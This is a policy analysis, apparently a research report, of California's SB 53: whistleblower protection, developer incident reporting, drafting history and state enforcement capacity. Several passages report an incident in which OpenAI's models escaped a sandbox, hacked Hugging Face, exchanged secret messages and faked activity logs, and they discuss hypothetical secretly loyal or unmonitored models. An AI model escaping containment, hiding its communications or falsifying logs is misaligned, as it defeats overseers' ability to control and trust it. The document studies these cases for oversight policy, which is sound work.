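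Keeping the name secret can weaken the state's case. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code Section 1042* (2011), a judge who upholds the privilege in a criminal case must make whatever finding against the state the law requires on any issue to which the privileged information is material. But the state generally doesn't have to name an informer to show that a search under a valid warrant was legal. The engineer's account could therefore justify a search of the company's offices without exposing her, if the agents found enough evidence to convict without her testimony.

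### What secrecy costs

Secrecy protects the employee, but it also stops colleagues from learning that someone has reported a concern. Suppose one engineer finds a strange entry in an access log and another finds an odd instruction in a training file. Each finding is weak evidence alone. If both engineers write to the Attorney General, they may not learn of each other's letters, and only his office can connect the two. If only one writes, the other may stay silent because she thinks nobody else has noticed anything wrong.

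The public also can't easily tell whether the two offices did their jobs. CalMatters pointed out that Cal OES's annual report won't show which models pose a threat. If the Attorney General ignored a credible warning and people later died, journalists couldn't use the Public Records Act to force him to release it. The insider who wrote it could still come forward, because the informer privilege doesn't prevent informers from identifying themselves, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect her if she tells the press.

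ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* reports that in April 2025 Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy and ethics adviser, and nine other former employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop the company's restructuring. Three Nobel laureates backed them. Bonta's office had already said it couldn't comment, even to confirm or deny that it was investigating. Because the group spoke openly, the public knew about the warning regardless of what either office did with it. The signatories had already left OpenAI, so the company couldn't fire them.

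## What developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services, and how that can test an insider's claim

Large frontier developers must regularly send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the agency. Officials can compare the company's dated account of events in these filings with an employee's account. But companies decide much of what goes into the summaries, and the Attorney General may have to get the summaries from the company instead of from Cal OES.

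### What goes into an internal-use summary

Internal use is when a company runs its own models, for instance to write code or do research, often before the public can use them. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these models are usually more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. Leaders who wanted to misuse a model would probably start with an internal one.

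Section 22757.12(d) of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to summarise for Cal OES "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models. It doesn't require the developer to make an assessment, so a company that makes none may have nothing to send. The company's frontier AI framework can fill this gap, because it has to cover internal use and the company must comply with it. If the company commits in its framework to an assessment every quarter, skipping one is a breach, but a breach would be very hard to prove if it commits only to assessments "where appropriate". Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on an assessment that has no minimum requirements, companies have an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less thoroughly.

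The company also decides what to examine and how much to write. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The California Legislature did not list required contents for internal-use summaries. A company could test whether its model helps with biological weapons without examining who has access to the model, and send Cal OES a two-sentence summary.

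Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives Cal OES another "reasonable schedule" in writing. The act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable, and it doesn't expressly let Cal OES reject a schedule. The Attorney General could argue in court that an annual summary is too infrequent for a company that builds a new model every few months, but the year might be over before the case got to court.

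The internal-use summary has to cover "any" assessment, whereas the transparency report has to cover those "conducted pursuant to" the company's framework. If an engineer wrote a careful memo in May about the risk of an unreleased model escaping control, the Attorney General could argue that the July summary had to include it. The company would answer that an assessment is a formal exercise, not one employee's opinion. The word "any" supports the Attorney General, though a court might hesitate to count every email that expresses concern. An employee who raises a concern internally would therefore be wise to write it up as a dated risk assessment.

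### An example: the unmonitored model

Suppose a company promises in its framework that a monitoring team will review everything an unreleased model does inside the company. In April, the chief executive and two colleagues start running the model on separate computers that the team can't see. On 1 July, the company sends Cal OES a summary stating that its monitoring covered all internal use in the past quarter and that it found no cause for concern. Three weeks later, an engineer on the monitoring team tells the Attorney General about the separate computers and gives dates.

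Without the summary, the Attorney General has only one employee's account of what happened on a company's private network. The summary adds a written claim from the company that conflicts with her account of whether the team could see those computers. He can check that fact using access logs and purchase records.

Breach of the framework is the easier charge to prove. The promise is public, so the Attorney General has to prove only that the company didn't keep it. If the company's summary told the state that its monitoring covered everything, the company can't easily claim later that it suspended monitoring for a good reason.

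He could also charge the company with making a materially false statement about its compliance with the framework, since the ban isn't limited to public statements. This charge depends heavily on the summary's wording. "Our monitoring covered all internal use" is a factual claim that logs can disprove, but "We found no cause for concern" is closer to an opinion, which the company could defend by producing someone who held it. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep factual claims out of the summary.

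If someone at the company had assessed the risk of the separate computers but the summary didn't include it, the Attorney General could add a third charge, for sending a document that didn't meet the act's requirements.

The comparison can also clear a company. The July summary might have disclosed that three people were running the model separately to protect it from theft, with the head of safety's approval. The engineer would then be right about the computers but probably mistaken about the motive. An official should also check which months a summary covers, because one sent at the end of March cannot cover what leaders did in April.

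### Getting the summary and proving it false

The Attorney General's lawyers may have trouble getting the summary from Cal OES. It isn't clear whether the need-to-know rule for these summaries allows another office's lawyers to read one, and section 22757.13(e) doesn't list summaries among the documents that the two offices may pass on. A company would argue that legislators left them out on purpose. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions in state AI laws confusing, because assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information about national security.

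The Attorney General has a good argument for seeing the summary, because only he can sue a company for sending one that doesn't meet the act's requirements, and he can't judge that without reading it. A lawyer investigating a specific accusation also seems to have a specific need to know. No court is known to have decided the question.

The Attorney General can avoid the argument by using an investigative subpoena to demand the company's own copy of its summaries. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only information that a company redacts from published documents, so the company might claim not to have kept a copy. Altering its copy would be a serious risk, because Cal OES holds the original. A subpoena for summaries also reveals less about an insider than one for a particular week's logs. The Attorney General could ask every large developer for a year's summaries, and none of them could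 be sure that an employee had prompted the request.

Proving a false statement is harder than proving a breach of the framework, because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In the example, a compliance officer who didn't know about the separate computers might have written the summary. The company would say she believed it was true. The Attorney General would reply that the chief executive knew the truth and that a company can't escape liability by keeping the author ignorant. The act doesn't settle whose good faith counts. An insider can help by finding out who reviewed the draft and whether anyone had told the author about the computers before she sent it.

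A company can also claim that its framework was ambiguous. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, it argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing its model (Fortune, 2026). That is a sensible standard for a company that writes its own rules, but the act doesn't state it explicitly.

The summaries are least useful for testing a claim that a company's leaders are trying to seize power, because they cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A company could accurately describe its tests for weapons and loss of control without mentioning that its chief executive uses an unreleased model to gather compromising material on regulators. The insider's report would then contradict nothing in the summary. The Attorney General could argue that the omission made the summary misleading,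 but he would have to show that it distorted something the company had written about catastrophic risk or its framework.

### When a company must report an incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than Cal OES.

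The act doesn't define "discover", and in a 2026 article on Mondaq, lawyers advise companies to define it themselves. If an engineer tells her manager about an incident on 3 March and the company's lawyers hear of it on 20 March, a report on 2 April comes either 30 or 13 days after discovery, depending on which date counts. Whether the company missed the deadline could depend on her dated message to the manager.

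An incident report needs to contain little more than a date and a short description. The company may amend it after learning more but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still want to know after a serious incident, including how the company detected it, how long the company took to contain it and whether there were earlier warning signs. An employee who worked on the response may be able to answer all three questions.

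Incident reports are easier than summaries for the Attorney General to use, because the act expressly lets Cal OES send them to appropriate state agencies. If an employee alleges that executives hid an injury, the Attorney General can ask Cal OES whether the company reported it. A missing report supports the employee's account only if the incident met the legal definition.

Cal OES could also receive fewer reports. It may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting standards. A developer can then comply by following the federal standard instead, even if that standard doesn't require reports to California. The developer would still have to send Cal OES its internal-use summaries, because this option covers only incident reporting.

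### The two definitions of a critical safety incident

The definition that determines what companies must report differs in two ways from the one that determines which employees are covered.

| | Business and Professions Code | Labor Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models | All foundation models |
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft | Counts if it causes death or bodily injury | Also counts if it causes only property damage or loss |
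| A catastrophic risk that comes to pass | Counts if it causes harm | Same |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death or bodily injury | Same |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Counts if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |

If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would probably have no duty to tell Cal OES, even if the model had cost billions of dollars to build. Employees responsible for preventing that kind of theft would still be protected as covered employees, because the wider definition applies to them but not to the company's reporting duty.

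SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models that aren't frontier models, but doesn't require it. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told legislators in August 2026 that one of the models involved in the company's accidental intrusions was not a frontier model, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

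News coverage of the incidents developers must report often leaves out deception by a model, the only kind that doesn't require harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026), for example, lists only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. An employee who relied on this list might not realise that a company had failed to report a model's deception.

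### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the July 2026 intrusion, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was injured and the known financial damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Shortly after the intrusion became public, Arnold and Llerena checked whether it met each part of that category.

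They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI but noted that public accounts didn't show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to what most people would call deception than finding an unexpected way to pass a test.

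The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also consider this requirement arguably met.

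The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt it, because the intrusion caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, far short of mass casualties. But a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one kind of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and models that can find an unknown software flaw, attack another company and falsify the record seem more likely to cause a very expensive incident later. A court could reasonably decide either way, but the case for a duty to report was stronger by September than it had been in July.

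Cal OES sided with the company on this question, at least at first. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, told the 10 August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR had not yet published its findings. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the deception category.

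OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told the same hearing that he couldn't yet say definitively how the law classified the incident. The company had disclosed its role 20 days earlier, so the 15-day deadline would already have passed if the law required a report. KQED noted that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, which is not the same as filing a report under SB 53.

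The wider Labor Code definition probably doesn't change the result. It could if the models had accessed a foundation model's weights and caused property loss, but these accounts mention stolen credentials and test answers, not weights. A covered employee at OpenAI may still have been protected in reporting the danger, because that protection, unlike most of the company's reporting duty, doesn't depend on someone having been hurt.

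### What companies filed in 2026

The reporting duties took effect before the portal opened. The article carried by Mondaq, first published on 29 January 2026, said that Cal OES had not yet released its official system and was giving contact details on its website in the meantime. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives no opening date, but it linked to the portal by 11 May, so the portal probably opened between late January and early May. A company that counted three months from 1 January would have owed its first summary around the end of March, when the portal may not yet have opened.

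Neither Cal OES nor any developer is known to have publicly confirmed an incident report under SB 53 in 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody filed one, because the public can't obtain the reports and Cal OES has yet to publish its first annual summary of them. It is also unclear how many companies have sent internal-use summaries. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which oversees this subject, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She may have been criticising the law more than reporting a finding, but as chair she would be well placed to know if compliance were obvious.

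Developers don't have to publish their schedules for sending summaries. A developer that departs from the three-month default only has to tell Cal OES its schedule in writing, though it could include the schedule in its framework. An employee who knows the schedule can tell the Attorney General when a suspicious summary was due.

Several proposals would require companies to report more. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. The current definition of a frontier model can already apply to unreleased models, but a model partway through training may not yet have used enough computing to meet it. Newsom's September order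 sought recommendations on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. In November, governor-elect Becerra promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Broader reports would give investigators more statements to check against an insider's account, though none of these proposals targets misuse by a company's leaders.

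### Sorting the reports

More reports would also require more sorting. Ziosi and colleagues write that early choices, including how to triage incident information, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They expect AI incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report a wide range of surprising events briefly and save detailed reports for a narrower group of events. A few severe incidents would need an immediate response, while others could wait until the company had contained the problem. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the reporting rules and to investigate when a short report leaves important questions unanswered.

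When a report accuses a company's leaders, a good reason to prioritize it is that it conflicts with the company's own filing on a fact that officials can check. The harm done so far is a poor guide, because a secretly loyal model may not have hurt anyone yet. The Attorney General can send a covered employee's report to Cal OES, where someone cleared to read the company's summaries could compare the two. If they conflict, that person could suggest that the Attorney General subpoena the company's copy of the summary, without sending him the summary or describing its contents.

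## What legislators removed before SB 53 passed

In September 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to send developers' incident reports to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General, who would otherwise have held both the company's account and the employee's. The amendments also removed protections for contractors, narrowed the dangers an employee could report, cut the maximum penalty and dropped outside audits. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a power to stop a model, but no version of SB 53 appears to have done so.

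### What SB 1047 would have allowed

SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 does not protect some of these people, such as a director who suspects the chief executive or a consultant who tests models.

The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, a declaration of the parties' rights, damages and any other appropriate relief, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The bill's penalties applied when a model had hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety. An insider's warning might therefore have supported a suit before anyone came to harm, but an imminent risk would have been hard to show for a hidden loyalty that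 a chief executive planned to use in two years' time.

Before training a model, developers would also have needed a way to shut it down, but the company would have controlled the switch, so the Attorney General would have needed a court order to make an unwilling chief executive use it. Two other parts of the bill depended less on management's cooperation. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards.

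Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. The passages of his veto message that the committee's staff reproduced don't criticise the whistleblower protections or the Attorney General's powers, and in them he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The veto is therefore poor evidence that he found either unacceptable.

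### What the working group advised

Newsom then commissioned the working group that wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group observed that many whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, but a company could put people at risk by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. In the passage the committee's staff quoted, the group wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting reports on a broader range of activities. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the group also recommended protecting contractors and third parties.

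SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to breach its published framework, so the law now covers the group's example. Legislators didn't follow the advice on contractors and third parties.

Adam Billen of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the September hearing that the last amendments brought the bill closer to the advice of the state's AI working group, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. They did so in one respect, by giving smaller frontier developers some basic disclosure duties. In other respects they moved the bill further from the group's report. Legislators removed audits that the committee's staff said were in line with the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. They also raised a threshold based on developer size from $100 million in annual revenue to $500 million, although the group had cautioned against thresholds of that kind.

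### How the bill changed in 2025

SB 53 began as a much shorter bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the version of 27 March, which protected any employee of a covered developer who reported a "critical risk". That term included mass harm caused by a model acting with limited human intervention. The model's conduct could be almost anything the Penal Code makes a crime when a person does it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence, including bribery.

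After the working group reported, Wiener added the duties on companies. An earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for 16 July describes that draft and the committee's additions. The additions included yearly outside audits from 2030 and a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut down a model it controlled. The committee approved the bill 9–0 despite renewed objections from technology companies (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)).

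Legislators amended the bill again on 2 and 5 September, according to the version history in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025). The committee reheard it on 11 September, allowing each main witness two minutes, and approved it 12–1. By 13 September, about a week after the final text became public, the Assembly had passed it 59–7 and the Senate 29–8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in mid-July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
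|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | Employees and contractors; developers also couldn't silence outside firms working on catastrophic risk | Covered employees |
| Harm that counts | Any serious harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
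| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Shutting down a model | Developer must be able to | Developer must disclose whether it can | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Injunction against a developer for the Attorney General | Yes | None listed | None |

Some changes made the law stronger. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Developers must now "comply with" their frameworks, whereas the 8 July draft only required them to write, implement and publish safety protocols.

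### What the changes mean for a report about a company's leaders

The July draft would have covered an accusation against executives much better than the final law does. It counted a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", even if a person gave the orders. In the hypothetical case of executives who direct a model to hack a rival, the engineer would still have had to show a risk of mass harm or a billion dollars in damage. But the company couldn't have argued that humans were supervising the attack, a defense the enacted definition allows.

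The words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have helped an employee even more, because a gradual takeover looks much more like a scheme than like a single incident. The employee could have argued that the whole plan threatened a billion dollars in damage even if no single step did.

Legislators also narrowed the list of critical safety incidents. The July draft included unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if it hurt nobody. It also included a model's deception of its developer outside a test designed to provoke it, with no need to show that catastrophic risk had increased. The final law does require showing this, which was the main obstacle to treating OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 as a reportable incident. Under the earlier draft, OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to report the intrusion, and the Attorney General would have had to review the report.

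The July draft would also have required companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The final law instead requires them to send confidential summaries to Cal OES. An engineer could have checked a published assessment against her own records and told the Attorney General which sentence was false, but she may never see the summary her employer sends to the state.

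### The reasons people gave

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the September changes as a response to "opposition concerns". Billen told the hearing that the changes came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and other stakeholders, and Wiener also mentioned working with the administration.

Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies worried about losing trade secrets and about being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". He said Encode wanted to protect the public but took those concerns seriously.

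Trade secrets are a weak reason to exclude most employees, because the April, July and final versions of the bill protected only reports to officials or to people inside the company, not to the press. The concern makes more sense for contractors, who may work for a rival the next month. But contractors do much of the industry's safety testing, and they often outnumber employees, the Public Press reported. Gandhi's point about unfair accusations is stronger, since even a baseless report could create months of legal work for a company.

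Business groups wanted narrower protections than legislators adopted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing law already protected people who reported illegal conduct and set a clear standard. They wrote that people would interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently because researchers working on new technology can disagree about what is dangerous. That is true, but their approach would not protect an employee who reported legal conduct that could kill thousands of people.

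The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft. Margaux Ewen, who directs its protection programme, told the Public Press that the narrower scope was "concerning" and that the broadest definition best protects both whistleblowers and the people AI affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people in certain parts of a company. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still listed both groups as supporters on 9 September, four days after the last amendments. But the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, so the listing doesn't show that either group approved of the changes.

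The committee's staff compared SB 53 with a broader bill that New York's legislature had recently passed. That bill protected contractors as well as employees and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. New York's governor later negotiated changes, and the state now relies on its existing whistleblower law for AI employees. In November 2026, Newsom's expert panel recommended that California protect contractors after all.

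### Whether protection starts only after harm

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so it covers employees who report the largest dangers before anyone has been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press is therefore wrong about these dangers when it claims that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt.

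The September amendments may explain the confusion. They limited several kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, so an employee who accuses a company of hiding a critical safety incident will usually be describing harm that has already happened.

For dangers below the catastrophic threshold, the newspaper's criticism is largely right. Suppose an engineer believes that a model running factory robots could escape control and kill ten workers. If the company has broken no rule, SB 53 doesn't protect her when she warns the Attorney General. After a fatal accident, the company would have to report the loss of control to Cal OES, and she could report the company if it didn't. The Institute for Law & AI similarly criticizes the act for not protecting people who warn that a critical safety incident might happen, even through the company's own channels.

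### What the drafting history can prove

When legislators delete words from a bill, courts often infer that they didn't want the law to cover what those words described. The inference is strong for contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill and the committee's staff told colleagues so. It is also strong for the deleted phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". An employee who argued that a year-long power grab was a single incident would be asking a court to restore language that legislators had removed.

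The legislative history is less clear about human supervision. The July draft covered certain crimes by a model acting with "limited human intervention", while the final provision applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A company could argue that an executive who gives a model a goal has intervened, even if he leaves it alone for a week. The change supports that argument but doesn't settle what "meaningful" means.

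SB 1047 provided for injunctions and SB 53 doesn't, so a company might also claim that legislators rejected that power. The Attorney General has a good answer, because the Legislature passed SB 1047 with the power in it and the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53 also preserves existing remedies, so the omission is weak evidence that legislators wanted to limit the Attorney General's powers under older laws.

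Some of the legislative documents were out of date when legislators received them. A week after the amendments made Cal OES the recipient of incident reports, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced a statement from Wiener's office that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told the September hearing that she believed the protection for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" had been in the bill since the beginning. The bill had protected warnings about mass harm from the beginning, but the staff summaries from April and July don't contain the phrase she cited and describe protection for employees generally. A court should rely on the bill's text over either statement.

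The record is much weaker evidence of why legislators made the deletions. The Public Press asked for documents showing who had influenced the bill and received only letters sent to other committees. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, but neither fact shows who asked for which deletion. Opponents also didn't get everything they wanted. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked legislators to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and to give companies 60 days to correct mistakes. Legislators made neither change, and the groups still opposed the bill unless it was amended further.

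There is also no sign that anyone narrowed the bill to protect executives who might misuse AI. The committee's September analysis alerted legislators to the general danger by quoting Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who warned that people who control powerful systems may use them to suppress dissent and spread propaganda. But the quote appeared in a background passage on wider risks to society, and nothing shows that legislators considered adding this danger to the definition.

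SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but lets it ignore those from the public. Last-minute lobbying in September can't explain that discretion, because the July draft already gave the Attorney General the same choice. The provision resembles a change that David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has helped California legislators draft AI bills, described to a US Senate hearing in 2024, when he said lobbyists often get "shall" changed to "may" at the last minute.

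## Staff, money and technical expertise in the two offices

The state budget for 2026–27 pays for ten positions to carry out SB 53, eight at the Attorney General's Department of Justice and two at Cal OES. The Department of Justice planned to hire lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, so the first person there to read an insider's report will probably be better at judging a legal claim than a training log. Cal OES has at least one employee who has worked on AI policy, but both offices would probably need outside experts for hard technical questions.

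### The Department of Justice's eight positions

The Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in 2025–26 and $2 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 2025 analysis of the bill. The money would pay for eight people in the department's Consumer Protection Section and for outside consultants. The department said it could carry out the bill only if legislators gave it more money.

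SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before the new funding began. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) includes eight positions and $2.2 million for the year that began on 1 July 2026, and $2.1 million a year after that. If an employee wrote to the Attorney General in March 2026, the people who read the letter may have had to fit it around other work.

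The department estimated that it would need eight positions. The September 2025 amendments then relieved it of companies' incident reports and audit summaries, but it still got all eight. Its staff should therefore have more time for employees' reports.

The department's separate budget request for pursuing illegal online gambling suggests how much litigation a small team can handle. According to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the department asked for two lawyers, a legal secretary and money for consultants, and expected to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. If half of the SB 53 positions are for lawyers, the same ratio of cases to lawyers gives two to four cases at a time. A suit against a leading AI company would probably need more than two lawyers, so the number could be lower.

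Antitrust is a closer comparison because those defendants are also large companies with expensive experts. MLex's *Calif. DOJ requests $4.1m for 16 antitrust limited-term positions in 2026-27* (2026) reports that the department requested 16 extra people for antitrust litigation in 2026–27 and 34 the following year, which is twice and then about four times as many as it got for SB 53.

The department can also move people between sections, since it has about 6,100 positions. Its cybercrime lawyers could handle a case against executives who direct a model to hack a rival, and its charity lawyers could question a nonprofit's directors. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations noted that the bill didn't clearly specify who would enforce its whistleblower protections, and expected possible costs for both the department and the Labor Commissioner. An engineer fired in retaliation might have to approach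 both.

The Attorney General could be short of money for a larger case. Penalties from unfair-competition suits go into a fund that pays for the office's consumer-protection investigations and prosecutions. The state borrowed $280 million from that fund over two years to support its general budget, and plans to repay the loans around 2027–28. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reported a projected balance of $1.9 million for 2026–27, down from $216 million two years earlier. The SB 53 positions don't depend on this fund, but a long suit under the Unfair Competition Law might.

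### Bonta's AI programme

In February 2026 Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Mediafax, a Romanian news outlet, called it the AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme and reported that it would strengthen the office's own expertise. Most of the work Bonta described concerned harm to users and to people in AI-generated images. His office was investigating xAI over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok, and he called it unacceptable for chatbots to have sexual conversations with minors or give them instructions about suicide. The office was still watching how OpenAI kept its products safe.

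Neither account gives the programme's size or mentions engineers. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* lists 24 items for the Department of Justice, none by the programme's name. The programme may be a label for staff the state funds under other laws. Besides the eight SB 53 positions, the department asked for four to enforce the California AI Transparency Act, which would bring the total to 12 positions and about $3.4 million a year.

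SB 69, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required the department to designate an AI team, recruit or train legal and technical specialists, and work with universities and outside experts. The department expected this to take 28 positions and $7 million a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill isn't among the newly enacted laws for which the department sought money in March 2026, which suggests that it didn't pass. If Bonta's programme consists of the 12 people above, it has less than half the staff the department expected to need under SB 69.

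A team that started with cases about chatbots and children could still be a good place to send an insider's report, because its lawyers would have experience getting records from AI companies and holding them to their published promises. But the team would need different evidence and skills to investigate a model's hidden loyalty to a chief executive. That loyalty might never appear in a customer's conversation, so there might be no equivalent of the harmful conversation that a parent can print out and send to the state.

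### The two positions at Cal OES

Cal OES got two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53. The same budget request included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The administration told the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee that legislators assigned Cal OES its SB 53 work so late that the bill's fiscal analysis included nothing for the agency.

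The Assembly Budget Committee says the two positions are for setting up one mechanism for reporting critical safety incidents and another for submitting companies' confidential summaries. It doesn't mention checking whether a company's account is true. The portal was already open when the new money became available, so the two employees may have time to read what arrives. They could read the large developers' quarterly summaries carefully, but they couldn't also investigate many of the claims in them.

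They may get help from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the portal. Cybersecurity staff usually know how to trace an intrusion and read access logs, which would help if an engineer reported that executives had directed a model to hack a rival. They are less likely to know whether a test of a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons was hard enough. The center is also due to write a guide to sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, and the state has approved about $1.2 million over two years for that work.

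At least one person who has studied SB 53 closely now works at Cal OES. Michael Chen worked on the Carnegie report while at Oxford and has since moved to the agency, according to the author notes by Ziosi and colleagues, which don't give his job there. If he holds one of the two SB 53 positions, the agency has more expertise than you would expect from its budget, but it could lose much of that expertise if he left. Cal OES had an acting director in March 2026, and a new governor may bring further changes.

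Cal OES has had serious trouble with another technical project, a new 911 system. It expected to finish the system by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million and the completion date had moved to 2030. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's staff wrote that earlier updates from Cal OES had omitted or understated significant challenges, which is a good reason for legislators to check the agency's accounts of its own progress. The project is only weak evidence about how the agency will handle SB 53, because a different division runs it and the pandemic caused some of the delay.

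### Whether the offices lack expertise or just haven't described it

Budget documents list positions but give few details about the people who fill them. An IT specialist might maintain a database or have a doctorate in machine learning, and the department could have experts under contract who aren't named in the budget. The absence of AI engineers from these documents therefore isn't evidence that the offices can't understand a technical report. Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows that his lawyers can turn technical events into a detailed complaint, although those events were already public.

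In 2025, the department told legislators that it couldn't implement either SB 53 or SB 69 without more money. This is some direct evidence of a shortage that year, though departments that want money have a reason to stress what they lack. It has since received its SB 53 funding, but the 2026–27 budget items include nothing comparable to SB 69's plan for building AI expertise across the department.

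Attorney General Bonta said he was building expertise, and the administration requested staff for Cal OES to set up reporting channels. Neither office claimed in these documents that it could test a frontier model itself. The Institute for Law & AI argues that both offices need access to specialists who can evaluate incidents and catastrophic risks, and that the two offices should work closely together.

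### What it takes to check a technical allegation

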